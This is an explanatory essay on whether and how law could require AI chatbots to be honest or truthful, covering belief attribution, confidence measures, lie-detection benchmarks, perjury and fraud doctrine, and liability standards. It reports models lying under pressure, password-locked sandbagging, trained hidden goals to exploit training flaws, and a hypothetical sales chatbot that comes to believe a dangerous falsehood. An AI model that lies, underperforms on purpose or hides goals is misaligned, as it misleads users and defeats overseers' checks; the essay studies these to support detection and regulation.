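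Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) concede part of this in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They write that a model that contradicts itself in two contexts may have different beliefs in each, with neither being the "real" one. They also tried to train a separate "honest-only" character into models without changing the default assistant. This failed, because the honest character still lied sometimes and the assistant became more honest. The result suggests that a model's characters are not fully separate, though they could share a tendency towards honesty without sharing beliefs. An investigator who claims that a chatbot believed the drugs were dangerous should at least show that it treats them as dangerous in several unrelated roles.

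### Several measures of internal confidence

A belief can also be more or less firm. Scientists often write that a model is "75% confident" of something. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) conclude that scientists generally mean this literally, that it is plausible but unproven that models have degrees of confidence, and that the usual methods might fail to measure them even if they exist. A calibration rule can avoid this problem by comparing a model's stated confidence only with how often it is right. Keeling and Street note that a model's figures could be calibrated merely because it imitates a well-calibrated person, and that the figures would be just as useful to someone relying on them, such as a patient. A rule that required stated confidence to match internal confidence would have to specify which internal quantity counts as confidence.

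One candidate is token probability, the probability that a model gives to each possible next token. Suppose a tester asks whether two drugs are safe together, and the chatbot gives these probabilities for the first word of its reply:

| First word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 50% |
| Sure | 10% |
| No | 20% |
| Probably | 12% |
| Anything else | 8% |

If we count only "Yes", the chatbot is 50% confident that they are safe. If we count every affirmative word, it is 60% confident. If we divide that 60% by the 80% total for affirmative and negative words, it is 75% confident. Keeling and Street reject all three measures. The third ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the question, and they see no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with a 50% chance of saying "Yes". The probabilities can also change if the tester rewords the question without changing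 its meaning.

Another candidate is agreement across repeated samples. If the chatbot answers "safe" in 95 of 100 attempts, its confidence would be about 95%. But the operator can change the result without changing the model. Before a model picks a token, it converts a raw score for each token into a probability, using a setting called temperature (*T*):

> probability of a token = exp(its score ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ *T*) over all tokens

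If a model says "safe" 70% of the time and "unsafe" 30% at a temperature of 1, it will say "safe" about 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% at 2. Operators can also restrict sampling to the smallest group of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of 60%, "safe" would be the only word left, and the model would appear completely certain. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no restriction, because these settings reproduce the probabilities the model learned in training. But they say nobody has explained why, even with these settings, the frequency of an answer should indicate the model's confidence in it.

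The remaining candidate for a measure of a model's confidence is a probe's output. Keeling and Street accept that probes can predict the truth of sentences better than chance, so the activations contain information about truth. But a representation of truth doesn't have to come in degrees. If a probe outputs 0.8, that is the probe's estimate, based on how closely the activations resemble those for true sentences in its training data, and the model may contain nothing that corresponds to being 80% sure.

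These measures can easily diverge on a single question. Suppose a chatbot reasons in writing before it says whether a patient's drugs are safe together. In 12 of 20 attempts, its reasoning leads to "safe", and in the other eight to "unsafe". The reasoning settles the answer before the chatbot reaches the final word, so that word has a probability of 99% in every attempt. A probe trained on short factual sentences gives "these drugs are safe together" a score of 0.3. If the chatbot tells the patient that it is 90% sure the drugs are safe, its statement is slightly too cautious by token probability, much too confident by agreement, and a lie by the probe.

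Matta and colleagues found that agreement predicted accuracy better than stated confidence did in their Qwen model. That is a reason to prefer agreement for predicting errors, but it doesn't establish that the model's confidence consists in agreement.

### Comparing answers with and without pressure

MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, measures belief from behaviour alone. The researchers keep 500 of its 1,500 examples private to check whether developers have tuned models to the public ones. Each example starts from a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). To find the belief behind a statement a model makes under pressure, the evaluators ask the model about the proposition in neutral terms three times, in separate conversations. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two indirect questions.

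*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the benchmark. Some prompts give the model a reason to deny a well-known fact or a fact stated in its private instructions. Others ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation.

A second language model reads each reply and records which version of the proposition it supports, if any, and a program compares the results. Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten leading models, ranging from 26.6% of the examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model was clearly honest on more than 46%, because models also evaded many questions. These scores date from early 2025 and are now less useful than the method.

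Ren and colleagues tried to keep the pressure from changing the belief itself. They excluded prompts that claim new evidence has emerged, because a model that then changed its answer might simply have been persuaded. They also excluded silly or plainly fictional scenarios, which partly answers the worry about characters. As a further check, they asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether its replies had been truthful, and its answers agreed with the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of cases. That is good support for the method across many examples, but disagreement in about one case in six would be a serious problem for anyone trying to prove a particular lie.

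By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, MASK tests a form of coherence. It doesn't show that any representation of the fact was active while the model misstated it, so it can't distinguish a model that represented the truth and overrode it from one that the prompt confused.

### Lie detectors on models that researchers taught to lie

Wang and colleagues compared a wide range of techniques for detecting lies and for making models more honest. They built five test settings from Claude models, using two versions of Claude that Anthropic has since superseded. In each setting, they had some evidence that the model knew better than it said:

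| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | misstates facts under pressure | It gives the right answer without the pressure. |
| Harm pressure | picks wrong answers when the user seems to want to do harm | It picks the right ones when the question is neutral. |
| Password lock | gets maths problems wrong unless the prompt contains a password | It mostly solves them with the password. |
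| Secret constraint | denies having received an encrypted instruction | It follows the instruction. |
| Hidden goal | denies that it aims to exploit flaws in its training | Unusual prompts can get it to reveal the aim. |

The researchers trained the models in the last three settings to behave this way. The harm-pressure setting is adapted from one in *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues. *Liars' Bench* includes many lies told without any pressure in the prompt, and these are harder to detect.

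The techniques could not use labelled lies from the settings themselves. This restriction is realistic, because an inspector most needs a lie detector where nobody can check the answer directly. The best way to make models more honest was to train them on unrelated confessions. In one example, a car-repair assistant has instructions to play down safety problems. It reassures a driver about grinding brakes, then admits that the advice was not honest when the driver asks. Training on such examples raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65%.

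The simplest way to detect lies was to show the model a transcript of its own conversation and ask it to score, from 1 to 100, how likely the transcript was to contain a false statement. This separated lies from honest answers with an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 when the honesty-trained version of the model was the judge. Both detectors rely on judgments made in a separate context, not on the model's state while it is lying. They succeed because models trained to tell a lie in one setting generally did not defend it in another. The method would presumably do worse against models built to lie consistently in every setting, which Wang and colleagues made no special effort to create.

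Probes did less well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had earlier reported an AUROC of 0.964 for a deception probe on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. When Wang and colleagues tried a closely matching set-up on Claude Haiku 3.5, they got 0.696. Training and testing the probe on only the last token of each answer, rather than on every token, raised the best result to 0.816. The results varied widely with the model and the activations used, so a regulator could not certify a probe once and then use it on every model.

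Specialised detectors may work better. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers found an internal feature that indicates the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and a detector based on this feature made no errors in the harm-pressure setting. The detector would be of little use for a chatbot that answers patients in full sentences.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In the most recent work on activations, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic look for the concepts that a model is prepared to express at a given moment, whether or not it expresses them. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. They call the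 resulting set of representations the J-space.

These representations meet the requirement of use fairly well. Anthropic reports that they help cause the model's performance on some reasoning tasks. For instance, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can then name the country's capital, currency or continent. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.

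An investigator could look for the concept of a dangerous interaction in the J-space while the chatbot tells a patient that two drugs are safe together. Finding it would suggest that the chatbot was lying but would not prove it, because an active concept does not show which propositions the model takes to be true. The same concept might be active because the chatbot had considered an interaction and ruled it out, or because the patient had asked about one.

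Finding nothing would prove even less, because Anthropic reports that the J-space plays no part in recalling simple facts. If the chatbot produces "safe" by simple recall, the lens may show nothing about the drugs, whether or not the answer is honest. The method looks more promising for lies that require planning, such as working out what a particular patient would find convincing.

### The labelling problem

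To measure a lie detector's accuracy, researchers need statements they have already sorted into lies and honest answers. But sorting them requires knowing what the model believed, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

The easiest way to label lies is to sort statements by whether they are true. This counts honest mistakes as lies, so a detector that scores well may have learned to recognise errors. A better method is to compare a model's answers with what it says in neutral conditions, as in MASK and the harm-pressure setting. This assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the conditions change, which is false under the character view. For MASK prompts whose instructions supply the fact, the evaluators skip the neutral questions and assume that the model believes that fact.

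Training a model to lie gives researchers more control, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty about what the model believes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their password-locked model might believe its wrong solutions, have no settled belief about them, or be confused whenever the password is missing. To look for evidence, they had the model write the user's next message after it gave a solution. This imagined message led the model to admit an error 77% of the time after wrong solutions, but also 40% of the time after correct ones. The difference suggests that the model can tell right from wrong solutions to some extent, but a single admission would be weak evidence that it knew a solution was wrong.

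Researchers also disagree about what to label as a lie. Ren and colleagues require an intent to mislead, which they build into the prompts rather than measure. Wang and colleagues require only that the model believe the statement to be false. They would count it as a lie if a user asked for a wrong answer and the model named Toronto as the capital of France. They would also count a false answer that a model gave in a moment of confusion, if it generally believes otherwise. This definition suits their purpose because it covers exactly the falsehoods that could in principle be detected using only the model itself. But few people would call either answer a lie, so the AUROC of 0.88 is little evidence of how well the detector would identify lies in the ordinary sense.

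Errors in the labels also limit what a test can establish. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, the final results matched their automatic procedure's in 86.4% of cases. If the hand labels were all correct, a perfect detector would still appear wrong about one time in seven when judged against the automatic labels. Researchers who use a model's neutral answers as labels also have to count a probe as wrong whenever it disagrees with those answers, even where it has found something that the questions missed.

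### What an inspector could do with 2,088 flags

Suppose researchers solved the labelling problem and produced a detector that catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags only 2% of other answers. A regulator runs it on 100,000 answers from the health chatbot, of which one in 1,000 is a lie:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other answers | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
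| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flagged answers, about 4%, are lies. This happens even with a good detector because honest answers are so much more common than lies that the 2% flagged by mistake outnumber the lies it catches. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

In a laboratory test where 30% of the answers were lies, about the rate of the more honest models in MASK, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A provider or regulator who quoted that figure for ordinary use would be badly wrong.

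Real detectors may be further from usable than this one. Wang and colleagues ran theirs on ordinary requests, and most of the detectors flagged around 5% of the answers. Some flags pointed to real inaccuracies, and the researchers could not say what the correct rate would have been. They thought it plausible, though they were quite uncertain, that such detectors could help find examples of dishonesty in a large collection of conversations.

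That is also a sensible use for the imaginary detector. An inspector who reads the flagged answers will find about one lie in every 23, compared with one in every 1,000 answers overall. For each flagged answer, the inspector can check the medical facts, put neutral questions to the chatbot and see whether the provider's instructions favoured one product. If a second detector's errors were independent of the first one's, using both would leave about 81 lies and 40 false alarms, so two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct. However, two probes that use the same activations are unlikely to make fully independent errors.

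A change in the number of flags could also justify an inquiry. If lies became ten times as common, the total would rise only from 2,088 to 2,880. It would rise by almost the same amount if the false-alarm rate went from 2% to 2.8%, perhaps because patients had begun to ask about unfamiliar medicines. The inspector would therefore have to examine a sample of the flagged answers before accusing the provider of anything.

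An individual flag cannot support a penalty, because the flagged answer has a 96% chance of not being a lie. Fining the provider for the total would be little better, since the detector would still flag about 2,000 answers from a chatbot that never lied. The inspector would need to prove the violation with evidence that doesn't depend on the detector, such as an instruction to conceal the interaction or a record that the provider knew about the false answers.

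## Should a rule test whether an AI system believes what it says?

Even if an inspector could show that a health chatbot had told a patient something it did not believe, lawmakers would still have to decide whether that should be an offence. Human law often punishes a false statement only if the speaker did not believe it, but those laws rely on facts about people that may not hold for AI systems.

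### How courts prove disbelief

George Magin told an American grand jury that he had never had any business connection with two men, Frank Wortman and Elmer Dowling. All three had held shares in the same illegal gambling ventures for years. After his conviction for perjury, Magin conceded that his answers were false but argued that prosecutors had not properly proved he disbelieved them. In *United States v. Magin* (1960), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. It agreed that perjury requires both falsity and disbelief, but it set different standards of proof for the two. Proving falsity takes more than one witness's uncorroborated word, while circumstantial evidence is enough to prove disbelief. There was a lot of such evidence against Magin. His tax returns listed income from the ventures, Wortman was his friend and neighbour, and the group was small and had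 to meet in secret.

An honest mistake is a complete defence to perjury. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), confusion and faulty memory also rule it out, but a witness who deliberately avoided learning the truth can be as guilty as one who knew it.

The English law of fraud follows a similar principle. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a person who sincerely believes a false statement does not commit fraud by making it, even if they were careless or gullible and had no reasonable grounds for the belief. Lord Herschell held that someone commits fraud by making a false statement knowingly, without belief in its truth, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true. Unreasonable grounds still matter as evidence, because they can be so poor that a court will not accept that the speaker held the belief.

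Lord Herschell thought a false statement was fraudulent unless the speaker honestly believed it. If language models have no beliefs, as some researchers argue, every false statement they make would count as fraud under his test, even a wrong birthday. That result is odd, but he was presumably thinking only of speakers who can have beliefs.

American securities law covers opinions as well as facts. Omnicare, a pharmacy company serving nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. According to SCOTUSblog's *An opinion on opinions* (2015), investors later alleged that a drug maker had paid Omnicare kickbacks to get its drugs prescribed. Pension funds that had bought Omnicare shares sued, and an appeals court held that they needed to show only that the opinion was false.

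The Supreme Court disagreed. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains that an opinion in a document offering shares does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. A company can be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out facts about its inquiries or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the opinion. An executive who sincerely believed the contracts were lawful, but had never asked a lawyer, might mislead investors who assumed that somebody had checked.

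Only the first of these routes depends on sincerity. If a similar rule applied to health chatbots, a court could ask whether a patient who reads "I believe these drugs are safe together" would assume the chatbot had consulted a drug database. The court could then check the provider's logs to see whether it had, without needing a theory of machine belief.

### Why the test works on people

A witness usually knows what she believes, so she can obey a rule against insincerity without investigating anything. The threat of prison gives her a reason to obey it. Jurors can judge whether she was sincere because they know roughly what people notice and remember. For example, it would be hard to believe that Magin had forgotten his partners.

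Jurors can't make the same inference about a language model. Evidence that its training data contained a case report of an interaction between two drugs would not show that the model had learned about the interaction, because models often fail to learn facts that appear only once.

The rule also works because people generally cannot choose their beliefs. If Magin could have made himself believe, just before testifying, that he had never done business with Dowling, he could have denied it sincerely and committed no perjury. People do deceive themselves, and the law on deliberate ignorance covers some of those cases, but few can do it on demand. Punishing insincerity therefore pushes people to say what they believe is true. It may not have this effect on an AI system whose beliefs can change in training.

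### How a system could pass an honesty test and still mislead

Evans and colleagues raise several objections to a rule that enforces only honesty. The first is that it gives providers a reason to build systems nobody can interpret. A provider that wanted its chatbot to lie could make its internal states so opaque that the concept of belief barely applies, and an inspector could never show that the chatbot disbelieved what it said. This could also happen by accident. If a system earns more reward in training when it can lie freely, training may favour versions whose beliefs the honesty check cannot detect.

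Lie detectors for AI systems are still so unreliable that a regulator would exclude practically every chatbot on the market if it assumed a system was dishonest whenever its beliefs couldn't be determined.

The second objection is that a system may have no single believer. Evans and colleagues compare such a system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim that other employees know to be false. We might say that the company lied, although the spokesperson did not. A pharmacy chain could build its health chatbot from three models. One finds documents about the patient's drugs, the next summarises them, and the last writes the answer. If the summary omits a warning from those documents, the last model can honestly tell the patient that the drugs are safe.

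A lawmaker could define the whole system's beliefs to include whatever any of its parts represents as true. But then the pharmacy's system would believe both that the drugs are dangerous and that they are safe, so the answer would match one of its beliefs. A truthfulness rule avoids this problem. Evans and colleagues point out that a company that created most of the system could be accountable for any falsehood the system as a whole could clearly have avoided.

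Their last objection is the most serious, because it would apply even to a single model that inspectors could read perfectly.

### A sales chatbot that comes to believe its pitch

Strategic delusion means that a system comes to believe a falsehood because training rewards it both for stating the falsehood and for being honest. Suppose a shop sells a herbal sleep remedy that is dangerous for people who take a common blood thinner. Of the customers who take the blood thinner, 10% buy the remedy if the shop's chatbot tells them about the danger, and 50% buy it if the chatbot says it is safe.

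During training, the developer gives the chatbot 10 points of reward for each sale. Because the law requires honesty, the developer also subtracts 10 points whenever a perfect belief detector finds that the chatbot has said something it does not believe.

| The chatbot believes the remedy is | It says the remedy is | Average reward from sales | Penalty for dishonesty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
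| dangerous | dangerous | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dangerous | safe | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| safe | safe | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| safe | dangerous | 1 | −10 | −9 |

The penalty makes lying a bad strategy, as the lawmaker intended, but the best strategy is then to believe the falsehood and say it. The chatbot doesn't have to plan this. Its internal processing varies a little between attempts, and training strengthens whatever processing came before a high reward. If some variations lead the network to represent the remedy as safe, training can strengthen them until the false belief is stable.

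Raising the penalty for dishonesty from 10 points to 1,000 would not help, because the deluded chatbot would still earn 5. If the developer instead subtracted 10 points for every false statement, the deluded chatbot would average −5, and telling customers about the danger would become the best strategy. To apply this penalty, the developer would have to know that the remedy is dangerous, or at least have a source for that claim.

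Evans and colleagues present strategic delusion as a possibility and do not report observing it. A false belief can also reduce a system's reward on other tasks. If the same chatbot handles safety complaints, and training rewards it for recognising bleeding as a side effect, believing that the remedy is safe would reduce its reward. A developer could avoid this conflict by using the chatbot only for sales. Evans and colleagues also consider developers who induce a delusion on purpose, and systems that change their own beliefs just long enough to state a falsehood.

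Fraud law would be hard to apply to a chatbot that believes its own false claims. If the chatbot were a human seller, its honest belief would be a defence under *Derry v Peek*, however poor its grounds. A developer who deliberately induced the belief would know the claim was false, so a court could at least consider the developer's own dishonesty. If the belief arose by accident, nobody would have lied, but customers would be in just as much danger.

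### Honesty as a supplement

Evans and colleagues do not want to abandon honesty as a goal. They think it may be possible to build a fully honest system, but that no system that says much can be fully truthful. They also suggest that some kinds of AI may be easier to identify as honest than others. A certification body could examine only those kinds and also check that the developer had followed good practice for promoting honesty.

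A certificate that an AI system says what it believes would be most useful where nobody can yet check the facts. If a research system claims that an untested compound is safe, evaluators can't check the claim against a reference work, but they might be able to establish that the system was reporting its actual assessment. That assessment could still be wrong, so the certificate should not imply that it is correct.

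Honesty certification might require close supervision of developers and restrict the models they could use, so many developers might not seek it. If certification were the only rule, those developers would face no standard. If a truthfulness rule covered everyone, certification could be voluntary, and a provider that accepted a less capable but more interpretable model could advertise its certificate.

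The two rules would also detect different failures. A truthfulness rule would penalise the deluded sales chatbot, while an honesty check could catch one that tried to lie but happened to tell the truth.

### Can there be a duty to believe the truth?

A lawmaker worried about strategic delusion might also require that the system's beliefs be true. Under Evans and colleagues' definitions, a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, so the two requirements together would close the loophole. But requiring true beliefs is much stranger than requiring honesty. Perjury law doesn't punish a witness for holding false beliefs, only for contradicting what she believes.

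Many philosophers think that nobody can have a duty to hold a particular belief. *How We Choose our Beliefs* explains their argument, which starts from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If people cannot choose what to believe, it makes no sense to say that they ought to believe something. The philosophers Bernard Williams and William Alston did the most to persuade others that people lack this choice. Alston treated this inability as a fact about human psychology that could have been otherwise, while Williams thought it followed from what a belief is.

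Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" that we can't acquire beliefs at will, and he contrasted belief with blushing. Most people can't blush at will, but only because of how their bodies happen to work. Belief is different because it aims at truth. If I could acquire a belief at will, I could acquire it whether or not it was true, and I would know this. I could then hardly regard it as a belief, as something I take to be true. Nor could I later hold the belief while knowing that I had simply decided to hold it.

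The argument has weaknesses. A handout for a Harvard course, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), observes that someone might choose a belief only where the evidence is evenly balanced. That person would not be ignoring the truth, because the evidence would not have settled the matter. *Believing at Will* (Hieronymi, 2009) discusses a counterexample by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who imagined a community called Credam whose members occasionally decide to believe something because it would be good to believe it, and then forget that they decided. This works only for claims that already have some evidence in their favour, and only if the rest of a person's beliefs can stay roughly as they are.

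Perjury law would not work well in Credam, where a witness could decide to believe a convenient story on the way to court and then tell it sincerely. A chatbot that could change its own beliefs whenever it needed to state a falsehood would pose much the same problem. Bennett's conditions also suggest that training could more easily make one believe that a remedy with mixed evidence is safe than that water is poisonous, because the belief about water would conflict with almost everything else the chatbot represents.

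Hieronymi agrees with Williams that nobody can believe at will, but she explains Credam differently. People can bring themselves to believe things indirectly. For example, someone who wants to believe that the lights are on in her office can switch them on. The members of Credam have an extremely short route to the beliefs they want, but they are still acting on their beliefs from outside. Hieronymi thinks beliefs are never voluntary in the way actions are, because a believer is answerable for whether the belief is true, however much good it would do to hold it.

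One reply to the "ought implies can" argument is that the law could place the duty on the developer, who can change a chatbot's beliefs by training even if the chatbot cannot choose them. Such a duty would make sense because it would require the developer to act, and would not require anyone to believe anything. Schools have a comparable duty to teach accurate chemistry, which does not require pupils to believe at will.

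However, the reply overstates what developers can do. Training can change what a system represents, but developers cannot always correct a single fact. OpenAI reportedly told noyb that it could not correct the wrong date of birth. And a developer who could correct a system's beliefs precisely could use the same skill to make the system believe something false but profitable.

A duty to give systems true beliefs would also add little to a truthfulness rule. It would matter mainly when a system had a false belief that it never stated. For example, a system that both discusses and orders medicines could act on such a belief. But an inspector could test the system's orders as well as its statements.

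Williams imagined a machine that draws conclusions from evidence and reports them but has no will, so it cannot choose to say anything insincere. He would have said that it had a kind of knowledge but no beliefs. If he was right, a chatbot that training had made incapable of lying would have no beliefs for an honesty inspector to check. Evans and colleagues use looser criteria for ascribing beliefs, which would avoid this result. Legislators would therefore have to specify which account a statute adopts.

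### Judging conduct instead

A rule can deal with self-serving falsehoods without mentioning belief. Evans and colleagues define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They suggest imagining slightly different circumstances and asking whether the statement would change with the facts or with the speaker's interests.

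An evaluator could try this on the sales chatbot by giving it one product file that mentions the danger and another that doesn't, and moving the commission to a rival remedy. If its answers changed with the commission but not with the file, they would be lies in this sense. But if sales rewards during training had already fixed its belief, it might call the remedy safe in every version of the test. The evaluator would then need a second chatbot trained without those rewards, which normally only the developer could supply.

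Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so laws that depend on intention might leave nobody liable for the harm these programs cause. Their more general solution is to treat an AI program as an agent acting on behalf of people, and to judge those people by objective standards of conduct.

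The law already has two ways to judge people without establishing what they actually intended. It can ascribe an intention to them, as when it presumes that people who injure others intended the results, or it can compare their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin would use both for AI. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human's liability would depend on recklessness, knowledge or purpose, courts would instead consider whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. If the law sets a stricter standard for humans doing a job, such as a financial adviser's duty to put clients first, the same standard would apply when a company uses AI to do it.

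They compare a chatbot that invents crimes to a defectively designed product. Its designers should choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and keep the system up to date. They should also warn users where the risk is high, though a warning would not excuse careless design. For the shop's chatbot, a court would consider whether a reasonable developer would have rewarded sales of a remedy without checking what the chatbot told people who take blood thinners. A developer can comply with this standard, and an outsider can judge compliance from the design and the tests.

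One could object that this treats AI speech more harshly than human speech. A public figure who sues a human critic for defamation must prove actual malice, but one who sued over a chatbot's statement would have to prove only unreasonable design. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law uses subjective tests mainly to protect human liberty. People who fear a lawsuit may keep quiet even when they have something true and important to say, but an AI program has no such fear. This reply is convincing about the program but less so about its provider, which may fear lawsuits as much as any newspaper and could train its chatbot to refuse every question about politicians. Ayres and Balkin recognise that listeners have an interest in receiving information, but they don't think it justifies a subjective test for AI. A court could still consider that interest when deciding which precautions were reasonable.

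In December 2023, two US senators introduced a bill that combined strict liability with a defence of this kind. According to Ayres and Balkin, it would have removed the need to prove a guilty state of mind for certain securities violations involving AI, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would keep more of the traditional approach. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies, and it proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. These factors would let courts distinguish a persistent sales strategy from a random error. But if they depended on the system's behaviour alone, a provider could be liable for a strategy that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. An objective standard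 is fairer to careful developers and probably easier for a court to apply.

### What freedom of thought protects

Laws that test belief can also threaten freedom. An American labour law of 1947, for example, required union officers to swear that they did not believe in overthrowing the government by force. The Supreme Court accepted that courts cannot "ascertain the thought that has had no outward manifestation", a passage that the Seventh Circuit quoted in Magin's case. To prove such an oath false, prosecutors would have had to rely on what the officer had said and done.

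Freedom of thought is a human right under Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The covenant sometimes lets states restrict how people express a religion or belief, but never what they think. Lawyers commonly understand the right to protect people from having to reveal their thoughts, from being punished for them, and from coercion or manipulation that would alter them.

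An honesty inspector would do most of these things to an AI system. She would read its internal states, penalise what she found and perhaps order the developer to retrain it. A government that did this to a witness would gravely violate the witness's right. But the covenant gives that right to people, and neither Ayres and Balkin nor Gervais and Nay extend it to AI systems. Ayres and Balkin write that today's programs do not exercise individual autonomy or political liberty. Gervais and Nay think that courts can attribute intentions to AI systems without making them legal persons.

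Inspecting what an AI system believes could still affect people's rights. If a state dictated what every chatbot had to believe about a disputed question, it could influence the thinking of millions of users, and limits on government control of speech might apply. That danger comes from the state choosing the beliefs, and a truthfulness rule that covered the same question would be just as dangerous.

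### What the company knew

Lawmakers who want to punish deliberate deception can also examine what the company knew. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that nonhuman legal persons have acted through human officeholders for two thousand years. Her examples include corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. The law can find, question, prosecute and replace these officeholders. An AI agent may act without such an officeholder, which is a good reason to examine the people who built and released it.

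Suppose a company tests its health chatbot and finds that it calls 120 of 1,000 dangerous drug combinations safe. An engineer reports the result to her manager, but the company releases the chatbot unchanged, and a patient later takes one of the 120 combinations and falls ill. An investigator can establish from test results, emails and release records that the company knew the chatbot gave this dangerous answer, whatever the chatbot believed.

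Much depends on how specific the provider's knowledge is. Every provider knows that its chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, and Judge Cason refused to treat that general knowledge as negligence in Walters's case. A test that identifies the particular falsehood is much stronger evidence. A high error rate on one kind of question falls between the two, and a court could reasonably expect the provider to fix the problem or stop the chatbot from answering such questions.

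Companies also have something like the spokesperson problem, since an engineer may know what the sales department doesn't. But an investigator can question both and find out who received the report. A statute could make this simpler by treating a company as knowing whatever its own tests showed.

Such a rule could lead companies to stop testing their systems. A provider that never measured how its chatbot handled drug interactions would have no incriminating results. Under the perjury rule on deliberate ignorance, a court can treat a decision not to look as equivalent to knowledge, but such a decision is hard to prove because a company can usually claim that it had other priorities. The duty to test that Ayres and Balkin propose is more effective. If a provider must run certain tests and keep the results, it gains nothing by avoiding them, and an investigator will have records to read.

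## How does training change what a rule can reach?

A provider's test records show what its chatbot did, but not why. Suppose two health chatbots are each right nine times in ten when they say they are "90% sure". One gives that figure because it reflects something in its network, and the other because its developer rewarded figures that matched the results. Both can satisfy a rule about stated confidence, but an inspector enforcing a rule about honesty or internal confidence would have to tell them apart. Whether the inspector can do that depends on what the developer rewarded at each stage of training.

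### Pretraining makes a model accurate about text

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose seven in ten web pages about a herbal remedy call it harmless, and the other three warn, correctly, that it is dangerous. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words that came next. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 70%, its average error on these pages is 0.61. If it gives 90%, the error rises to 0.76. This logarithmic score is strictly proper, like the Brier score, but the outcome it scores is what somebody wrote. A perfectly trained model will therefore call the dangerous remedy harmless seven times in ten.

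Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect pretrained models to be calibrated in this sense. If a model gave too much probability overall to the texts it considers likely, scaling all those probabilities down by the same factor would reduce its error. A training procedure that can find this adjustment should already have made it.

They also reprint a plot from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. It compares the probabilities the model gave to options A, B, C and D in multiple-choice questions with how often those options were right. The pretrained version was well calibrated, but exam questions are a favourable case because the text that follows one is usually the correct answer. A model could match the text about the herbal remedy perfectly and still be badly wrong.

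A pretrained network also seems to contain information that it does not use when it continues a text. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kadavath and others in which both direct questions and internal activations gave clues to whether a model's answers were accurate. An inspector could examine these clues only if the provider kept the pretrained version and gave access to it, and that version is not the one patients talk to.

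### Human preferences reward what raters can see

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model earns more reward for answers that people prefer. This removes some errors that survive pretraining. According to Kalai and colleagues, researchers have found that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Raters can usually recognise such errors, but they are much less likely to know whether two obscure drugs interact. Raters who compare answers all day may judge them by how competent they sound.

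*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if the model that predicts human ratings scores long and confident answers above accurate ones, training will push the chatbot towards detailed fabrications. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement of how strongly real raters prefer confidence. But it explains why a provider could follow its raters' judgements faithfully and still end up with a chatbot that hedges too little.

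GPT-4's probabilities were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. This could happen without the model losing any knowledge. Suppose a model's information makes option A 60% likely to be right and option B 40% likely. If it answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, it will be right in 52% of cases, compared with 60% if it always answers A. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the probability of saying "A" towards 100%, although A is no more likely to be true. The probability changes from a forecast of the text to a reflection of the model's choice of what to say, so an inspector who reads it as a degree of certainty will think the model overconfident.

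The GPT-4 plot also shows the calibration of token probabilities, not of the confidence the model stated to users. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Tian and others, which found that after training on human preferences, models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The same model might therefore pass a calibration test on one measure and fail it on the other.

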